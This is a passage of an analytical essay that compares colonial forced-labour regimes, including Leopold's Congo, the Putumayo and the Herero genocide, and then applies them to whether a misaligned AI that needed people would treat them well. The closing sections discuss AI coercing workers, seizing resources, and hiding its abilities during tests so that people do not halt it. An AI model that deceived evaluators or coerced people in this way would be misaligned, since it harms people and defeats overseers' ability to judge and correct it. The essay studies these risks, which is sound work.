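Annexation changed little at first. In Aruwimi, a district about twice the size of Belgium, the areas bordering Abir's exhausted territory became exempt from the rubber tax in 1909, but people around two other posts had to pay it until 1912. Van Oost and Henriet report that the tax brought in nearly 184 tonnes of rubber in 1907 and less than 13 tonnes in 1911. By the time the government abolished it throughout the colony, little rubber was left to collect.

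The Compagnie du Lomami, which held a concession in the district, had been losing money since 1907, but its agents kept sending armed men into villages. In March 1908 the people of Bolanda killed an agent named Weinhagen after his escort attacked them, and the governor-general withdrew the escort permits of the other Europeans at his station. That July, a village official complained that the company had taken all the women away to work. Van Oost and Henriet suggest that rubber collection may have become more brutal as the vines grew scarce, because people had to spend longer in the forest with little to eat.

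In May 1908, people around Isangi were still refusing to collect rubber. They took up shields and spears and told an army lieutenant that they would fight the Europeans and never collect it again. Three years later, the district commissioner reported that villagers near one company station always met its agents with arrows.

State officials could be as violent as the company. In April 1910 District Commissioner Lund took personal command of about 100 soldiers near the police post at Lokilo and attacked five villages that he considered rebellious. An officer later recalled Lund's order to "kill as many natives as you can". The soldiers killed 167 men, women and children. Three days after the operation ended, King Albert I, Leopold's successor, said at a colonial exhibition that Belgium no longer colonised by "exploiting a country to excess". Another operation in the district that year killed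 258 people.

Lund told his officers to leave the worst details out of their reports. His superiors noticed inconsistencies, and the governor-general ordered an investigation. Lund insisted that he could not have conducted the operation any other way. The minister in Brussels disagreed. Lund's successor told a subordinate to inspire trust instead of fear.

Such an inquiry was one of the few real changes since Leopold's time. Van Oost and Henriet connect it with the government's fear of another scandal, since Belgian socialists, British consuls and the Congo Reform Association were still watching. In 1912 the authorities also arrested five of the Lomami company's agents after British consuls complained about them. These cases cannot show how common such violence was, because Van Oost and Henriet chose incidents that had left unusually full records. They suggest that officials acted against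 it mainly because outsiders might find out, and usually after people had died.

After the rubber tax ended, the Lomami company turned to plantations and mining. It still needed Congolese workers and still used forced labour.

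## Other rulers who needed local labour

Forced labour outlasted Leopold's rule in the Congo, and other colonial governments used it too. Roes argues that the Congo atrocities look like a separate phenomenon partly because reformers concentrated on breaches of the emerging rules of colonial government and said much less about the causes of violence that the Congo shared with other colonies. In Roes's view, Leopold's political aims differed little from those of the most ardent imperialists in Britain, Germany and France. Like Leopold, governments short of cash granted concessions in French Congo and Mozambique.

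A rubber company in French Congo, another in the Peruvian Amazon, and the German army in South West Africa committed mass violence despite a need for local labour. The French in Upper Guinea and, from the mid-1920s, a copper company in Katanga showed more restraint.

### The Mpoko company in French Congo

In 1899 France divided most of French Congo among about forty concession companies. A firm from Lille received the country around the Mpoko river, near Bangui, just across the Ubangi from the Free State. According to business notices reproduced on the website entreprises-coloniales.fr, it had 2 million francs in cash capital and a term that ran until 31 December 1929, so the company, like Abir, could expect to be there for decades. Its stated purposes included planting and cultivation, which would have meant investing in the land, as well as trading in natural produce.

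The concession companies in the French Congo needed villagers to find wild rubber, and they could no more replace them with outsiders than Abir could. French law did not let the companies tax or police people. But the companies claimed that they already owned the rubber, so they paid collectors a little for their labour and nothing for the rubber itself. The colonial government helped by imposing a head tax that villagers could pay in rubber, and it passed this rubber on to the companies. In 1903 the head of the colony, Émile Gentil, told his officials that he would judge them mainly by how much of this tax they raised.

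Officials now had much the same incentive as Abir's agents, and some used the same methods. In 1904 they seized 58 women and 10 children to make a district south of Bangui pay its tax, and locked them up in the town. Within weeks, 45 of the women and two of the children had died.

The Mpoko company stationed armed guards in the villages and took hostages, much as Abir did. A French official named Guibet began investigating the company in 1906. His inquiry treated about 750 killings as established and about 1,500 as probable, but the case against the company's agents collapsed. Those figures cover one fairly small concession and leave out people who died of hunger or disease.

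France was a republic with an elected parliament, and no absolute monarch stood to profit from the colony. Its government still allowed a system very like Leopold's to develop, which suggests that such a system could arise without his character or unusual position. The colony's villagers had no say in who governed in Paris, just as their neighbours had no say over Leopold.

### The Peruvian Amazon Company

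In 1910 the British government sent Roger Casement to investigate a second rubber company, the Peruvian Amazon Company, in the Putumayo, a forest region that both Peru and Colombia claimed. It sent him because the company was registered in London and had hired overseers from Barbados, who were British subjects. Julio César Arana, a Peruvian trader, had built up the business and still controlled it. *Long-Term Effects of a Commodity Boom* (Araujo, Laudares and colleagues, 2025) puts his concession at 90,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Abir's.

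The company needed people who could find rubber trees in remote forest and bring the rubber out. It could afford to import overseers, but importing thousands of collectors would have cost far more, so it relied on the Witoto, the Bora and other Indigenous peoples who already lived there. Araujo and colleagues write that the company enslaved nearly 30,000 of them and extracted about 4,000 tons of rubber. That is roughly 133 kilograms per person, not much more than Abir demanded from one man in a year. This suggests that the company got very little rubber from the people it destroyed, though the comparison is rough because many of the 30,000 may not have been collectors.

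The Peruvian state was almost absent, so the men who ran the company's stations held power. They earned commission on the rubber they sent out, as Abir's agents did, and used armed overseers and armed Indigenous youths to enforce their demands. Collectors who brought too little rubber faced flogging, starvation, the stocks or death.

Nobody counted the victims. Some accounts give 30,000 as the number of dead rather than the number enslaved. Estimates from the time have the population falling from 40,000 or 50,000 to about 10,000 within a few years, but these were guesses, and part of the fall may be due to people fleeing to other rivers. Araujo and colleagues also find that more Indigenous groups became extinct in parts of the Amazon that were suitable for rubber. They count a group as extinct if it no longer exists as an autonomous community, which includes groups that merged into the surrounding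 society, so the finding doesn't measure how many people died.

Arana's collectors mostly took rubber from *Castilla elastica*, destroying the trees in the process. Across the border in Brazil, tappers worked *Hevea brasiliensis*, which can yield latex for up to fifty years if the tapper cuts it properly. A tapper who knew a set of trees and kept them alive was therefore useful again the next season. Araujo and colleagues cite the historian Barbara Weinstein, who argues that the difference in trees gave Brazilian landowners more reason to maintain a productive relationship with their tappers.

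Brazilian tappers were hardly free. They typically received half of what their rubber sold for, had to buy on credit from the landowner or merchant, and often could never repay their debts. The journalist Euclides da Cunha called them debt slaves. But the debt also gave the creditor a financial reason to keep each tapper alive, since a dead man could not repay it, whereas Arana had invested almost nothing in any particular Witoto collector.

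The trees cannot be the whole explanation, because power was also more dispersed in the Brazilian Amazon, where no single firm dominated a region as Arana's did. Since both differences were present, it is impossible to say how much each mattered.

Peruvian judges issued more than 200 arrest warrants, but most of the accused escaped punishment. The company went into liquidation after the scandal, by which time its methods had killed or driven off most of its workforce.

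### Extermination in German South West Africa

The Mpoko company and Arana's firm used violence to obtain labour. In German South West Africa (now Namibia), however, an army tried to destroy a people, even though the governor had explicitly asked it to spare them as workers.

The Herero were cattle herders who occupied much of the best pasture in the colony. German settlers wanted their land and herds, and also wanted the Herero as farmhands. After the Herero rose against German rule in January 1904, some settlers and officers called for their annihilation. Governor Theodor Leutwein objected, writing to Berlin that destroying the Herero would be a serious economic mistake because the colony needed them as cattle breeders and above all as labourers. He thought it was enough to make them politically powerless.

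But in June General Lothar von Trotha arrived, with authority from the Kaiser, to take command of the war from Governor Leutwein. After a battle at the Waterberg in August, his troops drove the Herero into the Omaheke desert and cut them off from the waterholes. On 2 October he announced that his men would shoot every Herero man found within German territory, armed or not, and would drive away women and children or fire on them. Two days later he wrote to the General Staff that Leutwein and others with long experience in the colony wanted to negotiate because they regarded the Herero as necessary labour for the future. Trotha disagreed because he believed that the nation had to be destroyed.

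Trotha had heard the economic argument and rejected it. He owned no farm and had no share in the colony's revenue, and he saw the war as a struggle between races. The first two premises of the argument from dependence may have been true for the colony, but Trotha, who commanded the troops, had no stake in its future labour supply.

In December 1904 the government in Berlin made General Lothar von Trotha withdraw his order to exterminate the Herero. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow had argued that extermination was unchristian and impractical, and that it would damage Germany's reputation and the colony's economy. The need for labour therefore had some influence, but it was only one reason among several, and a large part of the Herero had already died.

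The army then held surviving Herero and, later, Nama in camps as forced labourers for the state and private firms. By the army's own count, 7,682 of about 17,000 prisoners, or 45 per cent, died between October 1904 and March 1907. On the southern railway from Lüderitz, 1,359 of 2,014 prisoners died in eighteen months. The authorities wanted this work done and had just heard from Berlin that the colony could not spare these people. Yet they gave the prisoners too little food and shelter to survive the work.

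The usual estimate of the Herero population before the war is about 80,000, although Leutwein's own figure was lower. A 1911 count recorded about 15,000, with a few thousand more in neighbouring territories. The Nama fell from about 20,000 to 10,000. Ordinances of 1907 then barred Africans from owning land or cattle without the governor's permission and required them to carry passes, so most had to work for settlers. Employers complained of a shortage of workers and brought in men from Ovamboland in the north and from the Cape. The colony was therefore able to replace Herero workers, though it took on the expense of doing so only after it had destroyed the Herero.

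### The rubber trade of Upper Guinea

Collectors in Upper Guinea, an inland region of French West Africa, cut *Landolphia* vines, the same genus that collectors cut in the Congo. Their rubber also went to Europe during the tyre boom. If scattered vines and high prices had been enough to produce a system like Abir's, one should have appeared there too.

France's restraint came from not giving a company the sole right to buy the rubber. It had no general aversion to force, having conquered the region in the 1890s in a destructive war against the ruler Samori Touré. African merchants based in towns such as Kankan already ran long-distance trade across the region. They bought rubber from villages and carried it to the coast, where several European firms competed for it. They could also take some of it to Freetown, in British Sierra Leone, and French officials worried constantly about losing trade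 to that port.

This gave villagers and merchants some bargaining power. If one buyer offered too little, they could look for another or keep the rubber until the price rose. Collectors also cheated by mixing in sand, bark and other rubbish to make the balls heavier. A man would have gone to prison for this at an Abir post, but here officials repeatedly tried to stop it without much success.

The French government needed people to produce rubber, as Leopold did, but it took its income from customs duties and a head tax, so it could collect money from the trade without sending armed men to gather the crop. Import duties, which the Free State could not charge at first, made this easier.

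No estimate exists of deaths in Upper Guinea's rubber trade, and there is no sign that the population collapsed as it did in the Putumayo or the Congo's rubber districts. But not all the gatherers were free to refuse. The head tax forced households to earn money, and officials conscripted porters and road workers. Many gatherers were slaves of African owners, who kept much of what the rubber earned. Merchants and heads of households held most of the bargaining power. A slave sent to gather rubber gained from it only if his owner chose to share, or once he could leave, as many slaves in French West Africa did after 1905.

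Competition gave nobody a reason to spare the vines, and plantation rubber from Asia ruined the trade shortly before the First World War.

### The copper mines of Katanga

The most informative case is in the Congo itself, because one company there needed African workers throughout but treated them very differently at different times. The Union Minière du Haut Katanga was founded in 1906 to mine copper in the south-east. The colonial state held a majority stake in it and helped it find workers.

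*From Coercion to Compensation* (Juif and Frankema, 2016) describes why the mines had difficulty recruiting workers. They needed 10,000 to 20,000 men in an area of scattered farming villages. Local farmers could earn money more safely by selling food to the miners, and the rubber atrocities had made people suspicious of any European company.

At first the company recruited by force. From 1910 a recruiting agency with government support toured the villages, and officials agreed with chiefs on how many men each village would supply. According to the historian David Northrup, quoted by Juif and Frankema, the recruiter came with soldiers or company police and asked for about twice as many men as he needed, because half usually ran away. The chief received ten francs for each man and chose those he disliked or those least able to resist. The men went to the government post roped together by the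 neck and travelled on in chains.

From 1913 to 1917, between 70 and 140 of every 1,000 workers died each year. At those rates, between a fifth and more than a third of a group of men would have died within three years. Workers who deserted cited the deaths, the beatings, the bad food and their wish to see their families.

The company was short of labour throughout, so a shortage alone did not make it careful. It could accept such losses partly because it had another source of men. In 1920–22, 57 per cent of its workers came from outside the Congo, most of them from Northern Rhodesia, today's Zambia. Rhodesians usually worked six "tickets" of 30 shifts each and then went home. If a man on a six-month contract died halfway through, the company lost three months' work and could expect to replace him soon.

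In 1925 the government of Northern Rhodesia, which wanted workers for its own new copper mines, put a permanent quota on recruitment for Katanga. The Rhodesian share of the workforce fell from 41 per cent in 1923–25 to 23 per cent in 1926–27. The company's African workforce grew from 8,500 in 1919 to 17,200 in 1929, according to a University of Liège glossary entry.

The company responded by trying to keep the men it had. Three-year contracts replaced the tickets and became compulsory in 1927, and by 1931 they covered 98 per cent of the workforce. When a man died halfway through a three-year contract, the company lost eighteen months of his work, six times as much as before, and he had probably learned skills that a newcomer lacked.

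Management also encouraged workers to bring their wives or to marry. It lent single men money for a bride price, paid a bonus for each baby, and ran clinics where mothers collected milk, sugar and soap. Children ate three meals a day at school. In 1925 the daily ration for a couple with two children exceeded 10,000 calories, compared with 5,800 in the bare subsistence budget that Juif and Frankema use for a family. The share of married workers rose from 15 per cent in 1924 to 41 per cent in 1930.

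| | 1920–25 | 1926–30 | 1931–40 | 1941–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women for every 100 men in the company's compounds | 28 | 37 | 55 | 74 |
| Workers who came without a recruiter | 26% | 45% | 78% | 84% |
| Desertions, as a share of the workforce | 7.7% | About 5% | About 4% | 2.9% |

Wages also rose. A full year's pay, including rations, would have supported one or two families at bare subsistence in the early 1920s, about three in the 1930s, and seven or eight by the late 1950s. These figures assume that a man worked 312 shifts a year, which few short-term migrants did, so they are a better measure of what the company was willing to pay than of what families lived on.

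Juif and Frankema give no death rate for the years after the reforms, but other histories of the company describe a steep fall, to below 20 per 1,000 in the 1930s. Better medicine and healthier recruits probably explain part of this, and a company can also lower its death rate by sending sick men home. Still, the fall is too large to dismiss, and it fits the growth of families in the compounds.

The loss of the Rhodesians was one of several reasons for the change. The company paid its Rhodesian and European workers in sterling, and they had become increasingly expensive because the Belgian franc had been falling against the pound since 1919. It therefore trained Congolese men to replace some of the Europeans, and the number of white employees per 100 black employees fell from 11 in 1930 to 5 in 1936. Officials in Brussels had also begun to complain about violent recruitment. But real wages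 began to climb just as the Rhodesian quota took effect, and Juif and Frankema regard the sudden loss of Rhodesian labour as the turning point.

The Depression showed how far the new policy depended on a shortage of labour. The company cut its African workforce from 18,517 in 1930 to 5,065 in 1932, the year it agreed with the Rhodesian mines to coordinate wages. With so many men looking for work, the region's mining companies could neglect living conditions and still find workers, and the accident rate rose. Juif and Frankema's index of real wages in Katanga fell by nearly a quarter between 1931 and 1936, but stayed well above its 1926 level.

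Coercion also remained. In 1922 the colonial government made it legal to whip workers who broke their contracts. The government admitted in a 1925 report that recruiters illegally forced men to go. The company kept recruiting until about 1960, under milder conditions, and paid recruits less than volunteers. Africans in Katanga could not form authorised trade unions until 1946. When Union Minière workers went on strike in Élisabethville in December 1941, soldiers fired on the crowd and killed dozens.

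In 1938 a manager on the Rhodesian side praised the company's welfare work and said it treated women and children as the mine's strength, "under their discipline and control". Workers in Katanga became much more likely to survive and somewhat safer from violence, but the company fed and schooled their families to produce and manage a workforce.

Northern Rhodesia's own mines could find migrant workers more easily than Katanga's, and had virtually given up forced recruitment by the 1930s. They paid similar wages to Katanga's but mostly provided worse housing, schooling and medical care. Katanga, where labour was scarcer, used more compulsion and also spent more on welfare. Scarcity could thus increase both compulsion and welfare spending, as the economic models of forced labour would predict when scarcity has opposing effects.

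### Resource income and mass killing

The economics paper *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) presents a mathematical model of a conflict in which one group may choose to kill members of another, and tests the model's predictions on data about many countries and individual ethnic groups. The model predicts that mass killing is most likely where income from natural resources is large, labour is unproductive, the population is polarised and institutions constrain how the groups share that income.

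The last condition seems odd, because rules that require sharing sound like a protection. A much simpler example than theirs shows the problem. Suppose two groups of a million people divide 100 million francs of oil income equally per head, so the group in power receives 50 million. If it kills 100,000 of the others, its share rises to

100 million × 1,000,000 ÷ 1,900,000 ≈ 52.6 million.

The ruling group has gained 2.6 million francs a year, or about 26 for each person killed, but it loses whatever it earned from their work. The killing is profitable if the group took 20 francs a year from each of them in taxes, but not if it took 40. Doubling the oil income to 200 million would make the killing profitable even at 40. If no rule obliged the group to share the oil, killing would not increase its share at all.

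In this model, people are safer when their labour is productive, which supports a limited version of the argument from dependence. Esteban and colleagues report that their results confirm the role of oil, gas, diamonds and the model's other key determinants in comparisons between countries and between ethnic groups. This evidence is much broader than a handful of colonial histories, but it is observational, and countries rich in oil or diamonds differ from others in many ways that also affect violence.

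The model suits South West Africa better than the Congo. Settlers there could take over land and cattle once the Herero were gone, although Trotha did not kill them for that reason. In the Congo, Leopold did not have to share his rubber income with villagers, and the rubber was worthless to him until they collected it. His companies' men killed some people to get more work out of the rest. The example leaves out this motive, because in it deaths reduce the ruler's income from labour and never make the survivors produce more. A ruler who needs local labour may therefore be less likely to exterminate the population, but may still use terror to make people work.

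### What separated the two groups

In each of these cases, someone in charge of the economy thought the ruler needed local labour. The cases differed in how much the ruler lost from a single death, what workers could do instead of working for the ruler, and who controlled the armed men.

| Case | Cost of losing one worker | What workers could do instead | Who controlled force on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
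| Mpoko | Very low | Flee | Company agents and tax officials |
| Putumayo | Very low | Flee | Station chiefs on commission |
| South West Africa, 1904–07 | Low for the army | Flee into the desert or across the border | A general with no stake in the economy |
| Upper Guinea | Low | Sell to rival buyers, unless enslaved | The colonial state, which taxed the trade |
| Katanga before 1925 | A few months' work | Desert, or farm and sell food | Recruiters, chiefs and colonial police |
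| Katanga after 1925 | Up to three years' work and training | The same, with rival mines pushing up wages | The colonial state, as main owner |

No single condition explains every case of restraint. Rubber collectors in Upper Guinea were as easy to replace as those in the Congo, but buyers had to compete for their rubber. Katanga's miners had few good alternatives and their employer had the state's backing, but each miner became expensive to lose. Strong competition among buyers or a high cost of losing workers may be enough on its own to protect them. The violent cases had neither, and in the two rubber concessions armed men also earned more when they used their guns.

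South West Africa shows that a need for local labour protects people only if whoever commands the troops also wants that labour. Once Trotha was in charge, Leutwein's economic reasoning would have protected nobody, even if it had been flawless.

These conditions fit the cases partly because they come from those same cases. The cases are few and differ in many ways, so other lists of conditions could fit equally well. For instance, French Guinea, unlike French Congo, had established merchants, and mining copper takes more machinery than collecting rubber.

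These cases also can't be used to estimate how often rulers who need labour turn to mass violence. The violent cases are well known because they were so terrible and because somebody investigated them. France granted about forty concessions in the French Congo, and the Mpoko company is known for its killings largely because an official went there to count them. If a hundred governments had depended on local labour and ten had committed mass killings, a historian who chose three of those ten and two of the other ninety would find violence in 60 per cent of the sample, six times the true rate. To estimate the true rate, a historian would have to list every regime that depended on local labour before finding out what each one did.

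## Would an AI that needed people treat them well?

No AI has yet ruled people whose work it needed, so predictions about how a misaligned AI would treat such people rest on theory and analogy. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) begins with the writer Samuel Butler, who supposed in 1863 that "the machines will treat us kindly" because they would depend on people as people depend on animals. But people also slaughter many of those animals, as Olson's rancher does.

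### Mutualism and trade

Some optimists argue from mutualism in biology, a relationship between two species that benefits both. The partners can be very unequal. People could probably wipe out honeybees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. Even species that compete often avoid each other, because fighting does them more harm than moving away, and people ignore most of the species on Earth. On this view, an AI with goals of its own would most likely trade with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability would make conquest easier for it, but also these alternatives.

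The number of species that coexist peacefully is weak evidence for this, because most of them want largely different things. Species whose land people wanted are a better comparison, and many of them have done badly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) also considers what happens when the stronger partner stops needing the weaker one. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Mohseni argues that very unequal partnerships last only if the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction, as farmers do with livestock.

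The economics writer Noah Smith, as Mohseni summarises him, thinks people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did every task better, because the supply of AI is limited and some work would be left for people. Smith makes an exception for a world in which energy can easily be turned into more computing power, because it could then be profitable to let people starve and use the energy for AI.

Others hope the law can help. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Suppose an AI of roughly human ability wants to make paperclips. If its owners can alter or delete it at will, it has little to lose by deceiving them or trying to escape. If it can own property, it can earn money and buy wire, and stealing would put all this at risk. Salib and Goldstein expect many small trades to keep the peace, much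 as trade is supposed to do between countries. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that AIs have an inalienable right to own their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the computing power they run on. The contract would also protect AIs from each other, giving them another reason to keep it.

Even with property rights, an AI that could trade legally and also commit a profitable crime unnoticed would do best by doing both. Legal rights also protect people only while someone can enforce them. The Berlin treaty obliged Leopold to protect the Congolese, but for two decades no other power made him do so. Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from their argument because such systems might need nothing from people and have no reason to fear them.

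### What an AI would pay for people's work

In Mohseni's mathematical model, an AI can need people and still leave them worse off than they were before it existed. The two sides divide a fixed stock of resources. People must receive a minimum share, x̄, to keep working, and a share x_h to be as well off as they were before AI. The fraction of its output that the AI could produce without them is θ. If the AI cares nothing for people, exchange can leave both sides better off only if

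θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

Suppose AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, people then need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before. Suppose also that a tenth of the resources is enough to keep them working. Exchange can then benefit people only if the AI would lose more than a quarter of its output without them.

Even when a good bargain is possible, the two sides may not reach it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people only the tenth of resources that keeps them working, provided that refusing would leave them with even less. Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is people's share of resources and s is how productive those resources are in their hands. Before AI, people had all the resources, at a productivity of 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With a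 tenth of the resources at a productivity of 4, it is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 0.33. They would lose nearly half their welfare even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

Abir, whose collectors fed themselves, came close to this extreme. Mohseni also shows that if an AI can get the same input from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have if bargaining failed. Abir's villages were in this position because any of them could supply rubber.

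The model mostly treats humanity as a single party and measures humanity's share of resources. It therefore leaves out the possibility that a ruler kills some people to make others work, which could make the outcome for people considerably worse.

### Institutions that needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people fairly well largely because they could not function without people. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also by working and spending. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so most businesses have had to attract workers and please customers. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason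 to build schools and extend political rights. States that get their income from oil or similar sources have less need to attend to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will put every state in that position.

The Free State depended on Congolese labour, yet its men held villagers hostage and shot them. This shows that rulers can need people and still treat them badly. Kulveit and colleagues make a different claim, that people will lose much of their protection once institutions no longer need them. The Congo cannot refute that claim, because Leopold did need the Congolese. A counterexample would have to be a population that nobody needed but that lived well anyway.

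No entire population has been unnecessary to its rulers for long. Some groups come close, such as retired people and people too ill to work, and many of them live safely and comfortably, but they usually have votes, savings or working relatives. It therefore remains plausible but unproven that people need to be useful to stay safe.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while still relying on people. They argue that this reliance still left people with some influence, and that systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. The Congo's history only partly supports this. Abir's system did collapse, but only after 14 years, when the vines had run out. Leopold lost the country partly because Congolese witnesses reached people abroad who had some power over him.

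Kulveit and colleagues discuss labour, taxes, military service and popular consent together, and citizens of modern states often supply all four. Leopold needed the villagers' labour but not their consent. Kulveit and colleagues also say that a government cannot safely do too much harm to the people it recruits its soldiers from. Abir avoided this constraint by recruiting sentries from other regions. Human soldiers can still refuse to shoot, or turn on their commanders as the Force Publique did three times. A ruler with automated weapons might not face these risks.

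### What AI still needs people for

AI currently depends on many people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes testing whether AI systems could keep running and making more copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. Cotra, who works for the AI evaluation group METR, lists in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence the work this would take. Robots would have to maintain power stations and data centres, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct new buildings to house them. The AIs would also have to cope with shortages, pollution and rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

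Chips may be the hardest thing for an AI to produce without people. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), citing the OECD, reports that making a semiconductor can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals. One company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. A chip factory usually takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need between 4 and 16 gigawatts of power. People still have to build and connect the plants that will supply it.

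In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output to zero. Tractors and harvesters multiply what a farmer can do, but without people they would stand idle. A sector reaches what she calls "adequacy" when machines can just about keep it going on their own. At "parity", losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. These thresholds are useful because AI could do most of the work in a sector long before it could manage without people.

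Experts disagree widely about when AI could manage without people. In January 2026 Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debates her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent.

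Much of their disagreement is about robots. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots, but these are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is their "brains", which are improving fast. Lee emphasises hands, batteries and the cost of repairs, and notes that a robot may do 99 per cent of a job and still need a person for the rest. He also thinks that much of what chip workers know is not written down, so if everyone in the industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge. Both are making educated guesses, because nobody has mapped which tasks in the whole chain of production still need people.

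### How many people the need would protect

The first premise of the argument from dependence is that the ruler needs people's labour and has no substitute for it. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. But even 80 million people are only about 1 per cent of the world's population. The AI's need for labour would protect everyone else only indirectly, through the food, medicine, schooling and family life those workers depend on. In the short run this could protect a very large number of people, because chip and electricity production is hard to separate from the rest of the economy.

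The number of people an AI needed would shrink as machines took over more tasks. Cotra thinks this matters because an AI that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people might get by with willing helpers or a small group it had coerced. Lee doubts that so few would be enough, because workers would be needed in many places, such as at mines in Chile. But he expects that, a decade or more before robots can do everything, an AI could in theory run a society whose people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. Such an AI would still need workers, but they would be much easier to replace than today's chip engineers, because the AI would have the knowledge and almost any healthy adult could follow its instructions, much as Abir could send any man in its villages to collect rubber.

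While AI is still far from self-sufficient, its need for labour protects humanity from extinction, because an AI that killed everyone would destroy its own means of survival. Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion with a model of human and AI populations. If AI systems cannot recover from failures without human help, they weaken when the number of people falls, and then do less harm. Under their assumptions, the AI cannot drive the human population to zero. Their model does not imply that the survivors would be safe or well treated.

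People might also be safe once AI no longer needs them. Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett, who argues that an AI which does not need people also has less reason to harm them, especially if its goals are limited and satisfying people takes few resources. This argument is serious because much of the violence in the Congo was a way of getting labour, and an AI with no use for labour would have no reason to take hostages for it. Mohseni accepts that people could then keep what they had, but only if the AI did not want their land, energy or materials. If its goals had no limit, it would want more of all three, and people would have nothing to offer in exchange.

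### Work that force can obtain

In the Congo, violence often increased deliveries of rubber, because the work depended mostly on effort and an agent could weigh the result. This is evidence against the second premise, that violence reduces what a ruler gets from the people he needs. Some of the work an AI would need from people is similar, such as mining ore or digging trenches. An overseer can count the loads or measure the trench, and a frightened worker may produce more.

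Force would work much less well in a chip factory. A technician who knows which settings keep a machine working can do expensive damage through carelessness or withhold valuable knowledge without anyone noticing. Fenoaltea's distinction between effort and care suggests that rewarding such people would work better. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) summarises a similar idea from labour process theory, which studies how employers turn the hours they pay for into work. Managers try to control their workers but also need their initiative and cooperation to keep improving production. As long as AI depends on skilled people for its chips and repairs, it has a fairly strong reason to treat at least those people well.

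AI could also change how well coercion works. Abir took hostages partly because it could not watch its collectors. An AI with cameras at every workplace could often tell bad luck from idleness. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model implies that such an AI might seldom have to carry out its threats. Better surveillance might therefore reduce actual violence while making forced labour cheaper and harder to escape.

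An AI that needed workers might find it cheaper to pay them than to coerce them. Force was attractive to Abir because decent pay would have taken much of the value of its rubber. If AI made the economy many times larger, good wages for a few million workers might cost it a tiny share of its output, and it might not think coercion worth the risk of sabotage or resistance. But an AI that cared nothing for people and always wanted more would still have a reason to save even that small amount. The more reliably it could prevent resistance, the less reason it would have to pay.

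### Whether an AI could count on a future

The third premise is that the ruler is patient and secure enough for future losses to matter to him. Thompson's superintelligence is patient because it has no natural lifespan. But AI companies regularly replace their models, and an AI that expected its developers to retire it might plan only for the very near future.

In the earlier numerical example, a ruler taxes people instead of seizing everything only if his effective discount factor is above two thirds. Suppose an extremely patient AI facing the same choice values next year's income at 99 per cent of this year's. It would still seize everything if it thought it had more than about a 33 per cent chance of losing its position each year.

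Replacement matters less to an AI if its successor will pursue the same goals. A human ruler may care little about what happens under his successor, but an AI that only wants paperclips has no reason to care which system makes them. How far ahead it planned would then depend on whether it expected its developers to correct the next model's goals. Trying to fix a misaligned AI could therefore make it less patient, though leaving it alone would hardly be safer.

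A patient AI would have good reason to keep the people it depends on healthy this year, but also to invest in robots that could replace them in ten years. Leopold's companies ordered rubber to be planted, but they never stopped needing collectors in the forest. An AI might eventually stop needing people, and it could then stop treating them with restraint.

This creates a problem of trust. In Mohseni's model, people can stop the development of more capable and independent AI, and will do so if they expect a worse deal later. Both sides might gain if the AI could promise to keep paying people well, but it would make that promise while weak and might not keep it once it was strong. Mohseni therefore argues that any binding commitment should be made while people still have leverage. Goldstein (2025), who applies a theory of the causes of war to AI with broadly human abilities, also identifies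 problems of commitment, as well as failures of information.

People may not know how much time they have. If they would halt a very capable AI, it has a reason to hide its abilities during tests. Mohseni shows that well-meaning systems can have this reason as well as misaligned ones, as long as they lose little by hiding and people are unlikely to detect it.

### Copies, teams and rivals

The fourth premise is that the ruler controls those who act for him. Abir's agents had interests of their own, such as enriching themselves before they went home. Copies of a single AI might share the same goals and have no such private interests.

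But agents with the same goals can still fail to look after something they all care about. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and sending someone home cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The researchers told the agents to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. In some runs a single agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all copies of the same model.

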